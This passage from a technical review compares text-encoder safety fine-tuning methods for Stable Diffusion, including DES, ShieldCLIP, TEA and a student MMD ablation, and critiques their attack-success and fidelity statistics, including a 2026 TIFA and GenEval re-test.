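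ShieldCLIP, published in September 2026 by the Safe-CLIP group, keeps the paired targets but changes which vectors it moves toward them. Its training data start from real photographs and captions. A language model rewrites each caption into a version intended to be unsafe, and an image generator illustrates it. Poppi and colleagues labelled the text and images separately and found that both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs, just one was unsafe in 38.9%, and neither was in 8.8%. Safe-CLIP treated all the generated text and images as unsafe, so it moved many benign vectors unnecessarily.

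For an unsafe caption $\bar t$ with safe original $t$, ShieldCLIP's pull term is

$$-\cos\bigl(\mathcal{T}(\bar t), \mathcal{T}_0(t)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder in training and $\mathcal{T}_0$ the frozen original. Images have a matching term. Captions and images that are safe, whether real or generated, stay close to their original embeddings. Further terms are contrastive, which means that they raise the similarity of a matching text and image relative to mismatched ones in the same batch. These terms turn out to be essential. With cosine losses alone, the FID rose to 80.3, and a search for images from unsafe text never returned a harmful image while a search in the other direction always returned harmful text. DES avoids a collapse with cosine losses alone, but it trains only a text encoder and doesn't need to keep an image encoder in step.

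Poppi and colleagues compared the four methods on I2P prompts. The table gives the share of harmful images according to NudeNet and Q16 together, and the FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Target for an unsafe prompt | Harmful images, SD 1.4 | Harmful images, SDXL | FID, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 38.1% | 33.6% | 14.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | paired safe example | 21.8% | 8.2% | 15.7 |
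| SafeR-CLIP | nearest safe alternative | 16.8% | not tested | 25.4 |
| DES | least similar safe prompt, minus nudity | 3.9% | 16.3% | not tested |
| ShieldCLIP | paired safe example | 3.5% | 4.6% | 17.8 |

On the older model, DES and ShieldCLIP are nearly equal overall, and DES is better on the sexual category (1.0% against 1.8%). The large gap between Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP shows that a method with a nearby target need not give weak protection. Part of ShieldCLIP's improvement came from better data. Safe-CLIP's rate fell to 8.1% when it was trained on the new dataset, and ShieldCLIP's rose to 7.4% when it was trained on the old one.

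A nearby target does not guarantee fidelity either. SafeR-CLIP kept more of CLIP's ability to classify photographs than Safe-CLIP did on all six datasets tested, but its generated images had the worst FID in the table. Poppi and colleagues left DES out of their fidelity tests, so they did not directly compare how near and far targets affect fidelity. In its own evaluation, ShieldCLIP lowered the cosine similarity between prompts and images from 0.266 to 0.255, about the same drop as DES caused in Ahn and Jung's tests.

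### TEA: making two sets of prompts indistinguishable

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), first released in August 2026, also uses harmless versions of unsafe prompts, but it compares the two sets as a whole instead of comparing each unsafe prompt with its own harmless version. Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless "anchor" prompts for each. For example, an anchor for a prompt about a topless woman in a garden might put her in a summer dress and leave the garden unchanged. They then trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell whether a token's embedding came from an explicit prompt or an anchor, and trained the text encoder to make the discriminator fail. This is a form of distribution matching, with a trained discriminator in place of MMD. A preservation term keeps the anchors' embeddings near their original positions.

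The approach rests on a bound. Let $R_c$ be the share of explicit prompts that still produce the concept after training, and $R_a$ the share of anchors that do. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference, over a class of classifiers $\mathcal H$, in how often a classifier flags the two sets of embeddings. Suppose the best classifier flags 30% of explicit prompts and 25% of anchors. The explicit prompts can then produce nudity at most five percentage points more often than the anchors. The reasoning is that the denoising network sees only the embeddings, so it cannot treat the two sets differently if nothing in the embeddings separates them. The guarantee covers the distribution of prompts in the analysis, not whatever an attacker may write, and a trained discriminator only approximates the best classifier.

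On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA and DES had nearly identical average ASRs of 1.14% and 1.18%. TEA's CLIP score was slightly higher (30.72 against 30.48), and the undefended model's was 31.45. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA had a much lower ASR than DES (7.49% against 24.86%), but a worse FID (11.03 against 8.87) and a lower CLIP score (31.13 against 32.12). DES seems to have changed this model too little, so the results reflect how far each method moved the embeddings more than which target is better.

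Farashah and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate explicit prompts from anchors in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. TEA made the two harder to separate in every layer, most of all the last ones. DES had a smaller effect, as expected, since it moves explicit prompts far from their harmless versions. DES blocked the attacks about as well as TEA on that model even though it left the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart, which shows that the condition in the bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

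Nearby targets serve the user better when the encoder mistakes a safe prompt for an unsafe one. If the prompt asks for a shirtless man making lunch, a nearby target should still produce a man making lunch, while a distant one may produce almost anything. The choice appears to make little difference against known attacks on older models. A developer who would rather return an unrelated picture than risk a suggestive one might still prefer DES.

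### Why safe examples need an unsafe reference

All these methods rely to some extent on the idea that a vector is safe if it is close to safe examples. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, October 2026) tested this idea on replies from language models. The rule it tested averages the embeddings of replies known to be safe and scores a new reply by its cosine similarity to that average, called the safe prototype.

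The rule does not guarantee that safe replies score higher on average. If $\mu_s$ is the average safe embedding and $\mu_u$ the average unsafe one, safe replies score higher on average only if $\|\mu_s\|^2 > \mu_u \cdot \mu_s$, and $\mu_u$ cannot be determined from safe examples alone. Suppose $\mu_s$ is (0.5, 0). If $\mu_u$ is (0.2, 0.3), safe replies score 0.3 higher on average. If $\mu_u$ is (0.7, 0.3), unsafe replies score 0.2 higher on average, even though the safe examples are the same. Scoring along the difference $\mu_s - \mu_u$ avoids this problem, because safe replies then always score higher on average unless $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are equal.

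Kadadekar compared the two scores on three datasets with four fixed encoders, controlling for the topic of the prompt so that it could not reveal whether a reply was safe. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random safe reply scores higher than a random unsafe one; guessing gives 0.5. On the two datasets with human labels, the safe prototype scored between 0.457 and 0.545, and the difference between 0.588 and 0.738. On the third, labelled by language models, the safe prototype usually ranked unsafe replies above safe ones, with an AUC of 0.358 to 0.405, while the difference scored 0.754 to 0.793. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe replies were enough to recover most of the benefit.

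These experiments concern replies instead of image prompts, and they did not train any encoder. DES also pulls towards a particular safe vector, so it has a definite destination even if no one knows which direction is safe. But the results match two observations about DES. Its selected safe vectors had a positive similarity to nudity although they were the least similar to the unsafe prompts, and pulling towards them without the subtraction left an ASR of 38.50%. The target $s_i^* - \alpha n/\|n\|$ has the same form as $\mu_s - \mu_u$, a safe vector minus an unsafe reference. DES takes that reference from the single word "nudity". This takes little work, but the reference covers only what the encoder associates with the word.

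## Adding repulsion and distribution matching to DES: a student ablation study

DES derives its representation of harm from a single word, and it moves each unsafe prompt to its own target without controlling where the prompts end up as a group. In 2025, four Carnegie Mellon students tried to improve on both points in a deep learning course project, *Safeguarding Diffusion Models*. Kumar, Chien and colleagues retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DES, then added push terms, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and several other losses. The work is unreviewed, but it directly tests repulsion combined with distribution matching in a text encoder.

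Their best version had clearly better fidelity than their own copy of DES and almost the same ASR. They conclude that MMD restored image quality but slightly reduced safety, and that the push term then restored the safety. The results do not establish this, because the runs differ in more than the added losses and the differences in ASR are too small to interpret.

### The added losses

Kumar and colleagues keep the three DES losses and add to them. As before, $u_i$ is the original encoder's vector for an unsafe prompt, $s_i$ its vector for a safe one, and a tilde marks vectors from the encoder in training. Two of the additions are push terms. One lowers the similarity between an unsafe vector and its original position, and the other lowers its similarity to $K$ harmful concepts, where $h_k$ is the original vector for a word such as "pornography" or "obscene":

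$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{origin}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos(\tilde u_i, u_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\tilde u_i, h_k)$$

The origin term has no effect at the start of training. The unsafe vector is still in its original position, where the cosine is at its maximum and has zero gradient, so another term has to move the vector before the origin term can act. The concept term acts from the first update.

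The orthogonality loss takes its directions from data instead of from chosen words. Kumar and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings of many harmful prompts. They then penalise any alignment with the main directions $v_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\cos(\tilde u_i, v_k)\bigr|$$

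Because of the absolute value, this loss is lowest when the vector is at right angles to the harmful directions, not when it points the opposite way. The loss also has a weakness that the students do not discuss. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so it finds how harmful prompts differ from one another and ignores what they have in common. For example, the vectors (5, −1), (5, 0) and (5, 1) share a large first coordinate and differ only in the second. The analysis returns the direction (0, 1), so the vector (5, 0) gets a loss of zero even though it is at the center of the harmful set. With real prompts, the main directions might separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

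Multi-concept neutralisation replaces the DES loss for the word "nudity" with a weighted sum over several words, each of which it pulls towards the empty prompt $e_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\bigl(1 - \cos(\tilde h_k, e_0)\bigr)$$

This moves the vectors of the harmful words themselves, while the concept push moves other prompts away from where those words used to be.

The margin version of the losses stops training on a vector once it is close enough to where it should be. For safe prompts, with margin $m_s$, the main part is

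$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\bigl(0,\; m_s - \cos(\tilde s_i, s_i)\bigr)$$

With a margin of 0.9, for instance, a safe vector could turn by up to 26 degrees without penalty. Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine losses keep changing vectors that are already well placed, which can make training unstable. They add margins to the safe and unsafe losses of DES but not to the push terms, which have the same problem.

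The last addition is MMD between the unsafe vectors from the encoder in training and the original safe vectors, with a Gaussian kernel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} = \mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl(\{\tilde u_i\}_{i=1}^{B},\, \{s_j\}_{j=1}^{B}\bigr)$$

Its purpose is to make the moved vectors resemble safe ones as a group, so that the denoising network receives embeddings of a familiar kind and draws natural images from them. The full loss, with the margin versions left out, is

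$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\mathcal{L}_s + (1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_u + \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}) + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + \delta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{origin}} + \delta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mu\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}}$$

Kumar and colleagues never trained a model with all of these terms. They tested most additions one at a time, citing limited computing power.

### What the students ran

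They first screened five versions of DES on 1,000 COCO captions: one each with orthogonality, multi-concept neutralisation, margins and MMD, and one with both push terms. Plain DES did worst on every measure. The version with MMD had the lowest ASR, 0.10, and one of the lowest FIDs. They then tested MMD on 10,000 captions, alone and with the concept push.

| Method | λ | FID | CLIP score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
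| DES | 0.3 | 21.86 | 28.52 | 0.31 |
| DES with MMD | 0.5 | 17.98 | 30.57 | 0.41 |
| DES with MMD and concept push | 0.5 | 16.98 | 30.60 | 0.33 |

Kumar and colleagues infer from these results that matching distributions can let a few adversarial prompts through and that repulsion from harmful concepts blocks them again. They also write that the outcome matches their original goals of an ASR below 0.5%, a CLIP score of at least 25 and an FID under 16. All three models, including plain DES, met the ASR and CLIP goals, but none met the FID goal.

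### What the ASR figures can support

The figures are almost certainly percentages, although the percent sign is missing in some places. The students' formula multiplies by 100%, and *Safeguarding Diffusion Models*, Yu-Hang's web page about the same project, puts a percent sign after all three figures.

If the figures of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.33 are percentages of 10,000 images, they correspond to 31, 41 and 33 images. Counts of this size vary by about six from chance alone. The increase of 10 after adding MMD is 1.2 times its standard error, and the decrease of eight after adding the push is 0.9 times. Detecting a true difference between 0.31% and 0.41% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require about 56,000 prompts per model.

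That calculation treats the three sets of images as independent. If every model used the same prompts and random seeds, comparing the results prompt by prompt could be more informative. For example, if all 31 images flagged under DES were also among the 41 flagged under MMD, all 10 differences would be in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance. But Kumar and colleagues report only the totals, and even a prompt-by-prompt comparison would not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

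The figures might instead be averages over the four attack sets that Ahn and Jung used, in which case they depend on even fewer images. MMA-Diffusion's set has about 1,000 prompts, so each success there adds 0.025 percentage points to the average, and four extra images would account for the whole difference between DES and MMD. One success in the much smaller Ring-A-Bell set would add 0.23 points. Ahn and Jung's own averages are just as sensitive to a few successes. When they added a simple word filter to DES, the average ASR fell from 0.52% to 0.33%. The whole drop came from P4D, where apparently two prompts stopped working.

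More seriously, the ASR may not involve attacks at all. Kumar and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial prompts whose images NudeNet flags. But for the main experiment, they describe generating images from 10,000 COCO captions and computing FID, CLIP score and ASR from those images. They do not name a set of attack prompts for this test or say how many they used. If the ASR comes from the captions, it measures how often NudeNet flags ordinary pictures, such as people on a beach, and the undefended model would also score close to zero.

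The undefended model's results would resolve this. Its ASR should be near 78% if the prompts were attacks like those in Ahn and Jung's tests, and very low if they were captions. Kumar and colleagues name the undefended model as their baseline and write that DES kept its large advantage over that model, but they don't report the baseline's results.

The screening doesn't help either. MMD's ASR of 0.10% on 1,000 images is a single image. At its later rate of 0.41%, we would expect about four, but would see one or none about 8% of the time, which is not surprising for the lowest score among several versions. Plain DES also went from the highest ASR in the screening to the lowest of the three in the larger test. FID is unreliable at this size too, because 1,000 images are too few to estimate how the 2,048 numbers Inception uses to describe each image vary together.

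### How much of the improvement could come from λ

The improvements in FID and CLIP score are too large to be sampling noise. But besides adding losses to plain DES, the extensions raise the weight $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5, which should improve fidelity even without MMD.

In Ahn and Jung's sweep, this change in $\lambda$ raised the CLIP score by 0.61 and lowered the FID by 0.47. The student version with MMD improved them by 2.05 and 3.88, respectively. If $\lambda$ had the same effect in both projects, it would explain about 30% of the CLIP improvement and 12% of the FID improvement, and MMD could still account for most of the improvement in both.

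However, $\lambda$ probably had a larger effect in the student project. In Ahn and Jung's sweep, fidelity improves steeply up to about 0.3 and then levels off, and the students' copy of DES resembles a model on the steep part. Its FID is more than six points higher than the 15.44 Ahn and Jung reported. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to their random choice of captions, but random samples of 10,000 from the same collection should give much closer results. The two groups may have processed the images differently.

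The CLIP scores also suggest that the students reproduced DES poorly. The scores are clearly on a different scale from Ahn and Jung's, whose undefended model scored lower than the students' plain DES. They look more like those of Farashah and colleagues, who measured 30.48 for DES and 31.45 for the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the students used the same scorer, their plain DES, at 28.52, did much worse than DES normally does, and adding MMD only brought it back to the usual level.

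The batch size may be one reason. Kumar and colleagues list a batch size of 32, against 128 for Ahn and Jung, with the same learning rate and two passes through the data, which means 432 updates instead of 108. If they trained plain DES this way too, the encoder had more opportunity to drift from the original.

Suppose the students' plain DES behaved like Ahn and Jung's model at $\lambda = 0.2$. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 in their sweep lowers the FID by 3.80 and raises the CLIP score by 1.92, almost exactly the changes the students credit to MMD. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that $\lambda$ alone could produce improvements of this size.

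The ASR is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased ASR from 0.52% to 2.55% in the sweep, but by at most 0.10 percentage points in the student project. If the students measured ASR on real attacks, their added losses may have prevented most of the expected increase, which would be a considerable success. But if they measured it on ordinary captions, there was no reason to expect an increase.

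### Why MMD would help ordinary prompts

The MMD loss compares the new unsafe vectors with safe vectors from the frozen encoder, so it doesn't directly train the vectors for harmless prompts. FID and CLIP score both measure images made from harmless captions, so the loss can only improve these scores indirectly, through the weights that all prompts share.

DES sends unsafe vectors past the safe ones to targets on the far side. MMD could plausibly improve fidelity by drawing them back towards the safe set, because a shorter move disturbs benign prompts less. But a smaller $\alpha$ also shortens the move. Lowering $\alpha$ from 200 to 100 raised Ahn and Jung's CLIP score from 25.52 to 26.00, though ASR was 9.10% at the lower setting. MMD is only useful if it reduces safety less than a smaller $\alpha$ does for the same gain in fidelity.

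Kumar and colleagues instead wanted more natural images from prompts that were originally unsafe, but they did not measure the quality of those images.

The concept push also lowered the FID by a full point, and it is unclear why moving unsafe vectors further away would improve pictures of buses and kitchens. The simplest explanation is that FID varies by about a point between training runs, in which case part of the improvement from MMD could be chance too.

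### What the push terms add to DES

The push terms seem to introduce a new kind of force, but without a margin they only shift the target that DES already has. This follows from the form of the cosine. If $\hat u$ is the unsafe vector scaled to length 1, its cosine similarity to any fixed vector is a dot product with $\hat u$. The unsafe loss and both push terms for one prompt therefore add up to a constant minus $\hat u \cdot r$, where

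$$r = (1-\lambda)\frac{t}{\|t\|} - \delta_1\frac{u}{\|u\|} - \delta_2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|}$$

The sum is lowest when the unsafe vector points along $r$. The three terms therefore have the same effect as a single pull toward one combined target, even though they appear to pull and push in different directions. The preservation term and the shared weights may keep the vector from reaching that target, but the same would be true of any other target.

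The combined target is close to the DES target, because the concept push subtracts the vectors of other sexual words just as DES subtracts "nudity". In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the target (0.7, −0.4). Adding a push away from nudity with $\delta_2 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a combined target in the direction of (0.28, −0.45). Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to about 0.9 gives the same direction without the push.

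If the concept push did lower ASR, this may be the reason, since ASR in Ahn and Jung's tests fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased to 300. The formula also implies that adding near-synonyms mostly increases the weight $\delta_2$, and that the words have to differ to broaden the protection. For example, if three concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another, their sum has a length of 2.8, so the push is nearly three times as strong as with one word but points in much the same direction.

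The cosine terms have no margin, so they keep pushing the vector until it points along $r$, even if it stopped producing nudity long before. Clipping the concept push at zero, as Zou and colleagues did with theirs, would stop it early, so it would no longer be equivalent to a larger $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues thought of using a margin but did not try it here.

### Where MMD pulls the other way

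MMD can't be combined into $r$ because it isn't a cosine term. It depends on the distances between whole vectors and on the positions of the other vectors in the batch. It also pulls unsafe vectors toward safe positions, while DES and the concept push move them past those positions.

Ahn and Jung's experiments suggest that placing the target beyond the safe prompts matters, since real safe vectors made poor targets until they subtracted the nudity direction. One likely reason is that training moves a vector only part of the way to its target. Suppose that unsafe prompts start at 1 along the nudity direction, safe prompts are at 0.2, and the DES target is at −1. If training covers 60% of the distance, a pull toward the safe prompts leaves the vector at 0.52, still well on the nudity side, while a pull toward the DES target takes it to −0.2. A strong MMD term would pull the vector back toward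 0.2 and should raise ASR considerably. The small increase the students found, if it is real, suggests that their MMD term was weak.

How weak depends on its weight $\mu$ and on the kernel width $\sigma$, and Kumar and colleagues report neither. With a Gaussian kernel, the attraction between two points is greatest when they are one $\sigma$ apart. At three times that distance it is about a twentieth as strong. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than the typical distance between embeddings, every comparison between different vectors gives a kernel value of almost zero, and only the comparisons of each vector with itself remain. For batches of 32, the squared MMD is then

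$$\frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{32} = 0.0625$$

wherever the vectors are, with a gradient of practically zero. The MMD term would have no effect, and the whole difference from plain DES would come from the other settings. A loss that stayed at 0.0625 throughout training would reveal the problem.

If $\sigma$ is very large, MMD works but loses most of its detail. The squared MMD is then approximately

$$\frac{\|\bar u - \bar s\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

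where $\bar u$ and $\bar s$ are the averages of the unsafe and safe vectors. The term pulls the two averages together and ignores how the vectors spread around them. This would directly oppose the subtraction in DES, which shifts all the unsafe targets in one common direction.

At a moderate width, MMD could complement repulsion. Its formula includes the average closeness among the unsafe vectors, so lowering the loss spreads them apart. The concept push does the opposite because it moves every unsafe vector toward the same direction. A large $\alpha$ also draws them together. MMD could keep the unsafe prompts from collapsing onto one point while the push keeps them away from harmful concepts. This is a better argument for the combination than the measured ASR, but the students did not measure how far the unsafe vectors spread.

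### Why the safe and unsafe prompts separate

Kumar and colleagues plot the safe and unsafe embeddings with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. In the original encoder, the two groups overlap heavily. After training with MMD and the concept push, they are "almost linearly separable", which the students take as evidence of a barrier between harmful and harmless meanings.

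But MMD was supposed to make the unsafe vectors resemble the safe ones, so if it had worked, the two sets should overlap at least as much as before. Ahn and Jung also published t-SNE plots, in which adversarial prompts move into the safe region after training with DES, and took this as a sign of success. The two plots use different prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if both mixing and separation count as success, the plots are a weak test.

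A linear classifier can separate safe and unsafe vectors even when the MMD between them is low. Suppose that the vectors have 768 coordinates, each varying with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two sets differ only by a shift of 4 in one coordinate. A linear classifier using that coordinate would be right about 98% of the time. But the average squared distance between a safe vector and an unsafe one would be 1,552, compared with 1,536 between two safe ones. With $\sigma$ set to the typical distance, the shift would add only about 0.006 to the squared MMD. In batches of 32, comparing each vector with itself adds about 0.025 even when both sets come from the same distribution, so the MMD term would have little left to reduce.

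This example doesn't explain the students' plot, however. A safe vector would have about as many unsafe nearest neighbours as safe ones, so t-SNE would mix the two sets. Separation in the plot suggests a larger difference. The plot shows safe vectors from the retrained encoder, whereas MMD compares against the original ones, so the two sets could separate if the safe vectors had moved a long way despite the preservation term. More likely, the DES targets and the concept push outweighed MMD, and the unsafe vectors never matched the safe ones.

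A mismatch between the distributions does not make the model unsafe, as the comparison between DES and TEA showed. But if the distributions did not match, matching them cannot be why fidelity improved.

### A controlled test

The most obvious gap is a model with the concept push and without MMD. The final test has no such run, and the screening only tried the concept push together with the origin push. A controlled test would train four versions, namely DES alone, with MMD, with the concept push and with both, using the same $\lambda$, $\alpha$, batch size and number of updates. It would then be possible to calculate

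$$(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{both}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{MMD}}) - (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{push}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{DES}})$$

A negative result would mean that the push lowers ASR more when MMD is present, as expected if the push repairs damage that MMD causes. A result near zero would mean that the push helps equally with and without MMD. In the student project, the first bracket is −0.08 percentage points, so the total would be zero if the concept push alone had lowered DES's ASR from 0.31% to 0.23%.

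Even with equal settings, a fair comparison requires testing each version at several values of $\lambda$, because any added term changes the balance between safety and fidelity. Researchers can then plot each version's ASR against its fidelity as a curve. If MMD only moves the model along plain DES's curve, changing $\lambda$ would have the same effect with less effort. MMD is worth adding only if it gives a lower ASR than plain DES at the same fidelity.

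Two further versions would test the role of the push. One would drop the push and raise $\alpha$ instead, which the algebra above predicts will make little difference. The other would clip the push at zero, to see whether stopping early preserves more fidelity. For the versions with MMD, researchers should report $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and measure the MMD on held-out prompts before and after training. Otherwise, if MMD doesn't improve the model, the reason could simply be that it never brought the distributions together.

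Training four versions at five values of $\lambda$, each with five random seeds, would produce 100 encoders. At the 90 seconds per encoder that Ahn and Jung report, this would take two and a half hours on their hardware. But generating 10,000 images per encoder would mean a million images, so it would make sense to screen the encoders by CLIP score on fewer captions, and to compute FID only for the most promising ones and the matching plain DES models.

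The attacks should be strong enough to succeed fairly often, because differences between very low success rates are hard to detect. UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded against DES about 18% of the time, would be suitable. About 290 prompts per version would usually be enough to distinguish 18% from 10%. The study should also run every test on the undefended model.

FID and CLIP score are also not enough to measure fidelity. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues found that DES lowers TIFA by 6.2%, a loss that may not show up in those two scores. TIFA has a model answer questions about the details of an image and compares the answers with the prompt. A fair test of MMD should also include images from the unsafe prompts, since Kumar and colleagues wanted MMD to improve those images. Researchers could check how well each one fits the harmless version of its prompt in CoPro.

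## What FID and CLIP score missed: the 2026 re-test of DES

Ahn and Jung judged the fidelity of DES mainly by FID and CLIP score, and it appeared to do little harm by either measure. This is normal in the field. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) list twelve earlier safety methods whose developers relied on FID, CLIP score or both. They re-tested eight methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with benchmarks that check whether an image contains what its prompt describes.

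On the main benchmark, DES scored 6.2% lower than the undefended model, although its FID improved. Yousaf and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how the text encoder arranges harmless prompts, and they add two terms to DES that recover most of it. The drop and the recovery both look real, but the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker.

### Why the two scores can stay level

FID doesn't use the prompts. Shuffling 10,000 images so that each was paired with the wrong prompt would leave the FID unchanged. If a model draws two vases when the prompt specifies three, the image is still an ordinary picture of vases, and FID doesn't detect the mismatch.

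CLIP score uses the prompt, but it reduces the prompt and the image to one vector each. The captions "two red vases" and "three red vases" have similar vectors, so a wrong count lowers the score only slightly. CLIP is also known to be poor at counting and at linking each property to the right object. In one example from Yousaf and colleagues, a defended model leaves out the yellow beak that the prompt specified. In another, it gets the number and colours of some vases wrong. Both faulty images have higher CLIP scores than the correct ones.

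### Checking images against their prompts

TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness Evaluation with Question Answering) breaks a prompt into questions. If the prompt describes a small blue book on a large red one, a question might be what colour the small book is. A second model answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the percentage of its answers that match the prompt. *TIFA* (2023) takes its 4,081 prompts from COCO captions and three other collections, and provides 25,829 questions, two-thirds of which are yes-or-no. Yousaf and colleagues generated one image for each prompt. They replaced the original question-answering model with a newer one from the Qwen family, so their scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

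*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) uses an object detector to find and count the objects in an image, and another model to check their colours. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories. Yousaf and colleagues left out two, the positions of objects and the matching of colours to several objects, because the undefended model already fails at both.

The table lists all the models by TIFA score. SLD steers each image away from unsafe concepts during generation, while RECE, STEREO and MACE change the denoising network. SAGE is the new version of DES. The ASR is an average over five sets of prompts.

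| Model | TIFA | GenEval | CLIP score | FID | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
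| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES lost 4.7 points on TIFA and 4.1 on GenEval. Each TIFA score would have a standard error of about 0.3 points if the questions were independent. Several questions share an image, so the true error is larger, but it is still far too small to explain the TIFA loss. DES still kept more fidelity than the other two earlier methods with an ASR below 3%, which supports Ahn and Jung's claim that DES improved on AdvUnlearn.

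CLIP score puts the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD, with a correlation of 0.97. But the loss looks smaller in CLIP score, where one point corresponds to about four points of TIFA across these models. The drop from 26.5 to 25.5 under DES was therefore already a sign of noticeable damage. FID was more misleading because it ranked DES above the undefended model.

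DES lowered scores more on long prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the undefended model scored 56.1. DES scored 44.5, about a fifth lower, and SAGE scored 53.0. Long prompts contain more details that a model can get wrong. With only 100 prompts, these scores are rough estimates.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also a weak generator by current standards. When a GenEval prompt asked for two objects, it drew both only 34.9% of the time. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and revises images during generation, reaches 100% in the same category. It is unclear whether DES would degrade a stronger generator as much.

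### Food suffers most

TIFA sorts its questions into eleven categories.

| Category | Undefended | DES | Loss under DES | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 13.0 | 83.5 |
| Material | 83.7 | 74.6 | 9.1 | 83.7 |
| Colour | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 79.6 |
| Object | 78.9 | 73.2 | 5.7 | 77.6 |
| Activity | 68.2 | 63.5 | 4.7 | 66.3 |
| Location | 89.8 | 85.4 | 4.4 | 88.3 |
| Shape | 58.0 | 53.6 | 4.4 | 58.0 |
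| Animal | 82.8 | 78.5 | 4.3 | 80.8 |
| Counting | 63.6 | 59.3 | 4.3 | 61.1 |
| Other attributes | 79.6 | 77.4 | 2.2 | 80.1 |
| Spatial relations | 52.9 | 51.7 | 1.2 | 53.8 |

The food score fell by 13.0 percentage points, or 15.5% of its original value, though Yousaf and colleagues describe the loss as 13.0%. They emphasise counts, attributes and relations, but the largest losses for DES are in food and materials. The score for spatial relations barely changed, perhaps because the undefended model was already bad at them.

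Some of these categories are small. Almost all the shape scores in the re-test are multiples of 1/69, which suggests the category has only about 69 questions. RECE scored 66.7 on shape, 8.7 points more than the undefended model. Removing nudity is unlikely to make a model better at drawing shapes, so the gain is probably due to chance.

When Yousaf and colleagues compared TIFA with CLIP score by category, they found that images from DES had a CLIP score of about 0.30 (out of a maximum of 1) in every category, including food, and concluded that CLIP score had missed the damage. But they did not compare these scores with the undefended model's scores in the same categories. If the undefended model had scored higher on food, CLIP score would have detected the damage.

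### Two ways for embeddings to lose their structure

The explanation that Yousaf and colleagues propose has two parts, which together they call semantic collapse. The embeddings of harmless prompts move closer together, and prompts acquire different nearest neighbours. To measure the first, they scale the embeddings of $B$ harmless prompts to length 1 and take the average squared distance from their mean $\bar z$:

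$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i - \bar z\|^2, \qquad R_s = \frac{S_\theta}{S_0}$$

$S_\theta$ is the spread in the retrained encoder and $S_0$ is the spread in the original. A ratio $R_s$ below 1 means the embeddings have contracted. Because every vector has length 1, $S$ equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Contraction therefore means the denoising network receives more similar embeddings for different harmless prompts.

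The second measure compares the $K$ nearest neighbours of each prompt before and after training:

$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^{(0)} \cap N_i^{(\theta)}|}{|N_i^{(0)} \cup N_i^{(\theta)}|}$$

Here $N_i^{(0)}$ is the set of neighbours in the original encoder and $N_i^{(\theta)}$ the set in the retrained one. The result, called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 if all the neighbours stay the same and 0 if none do. With $K = 5$, keeping three neighbours gives 3/7, or 0.43, and keeping four gives 4/6, or 0.67.

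| Model | Spread ratio | Jaccard similarity | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |
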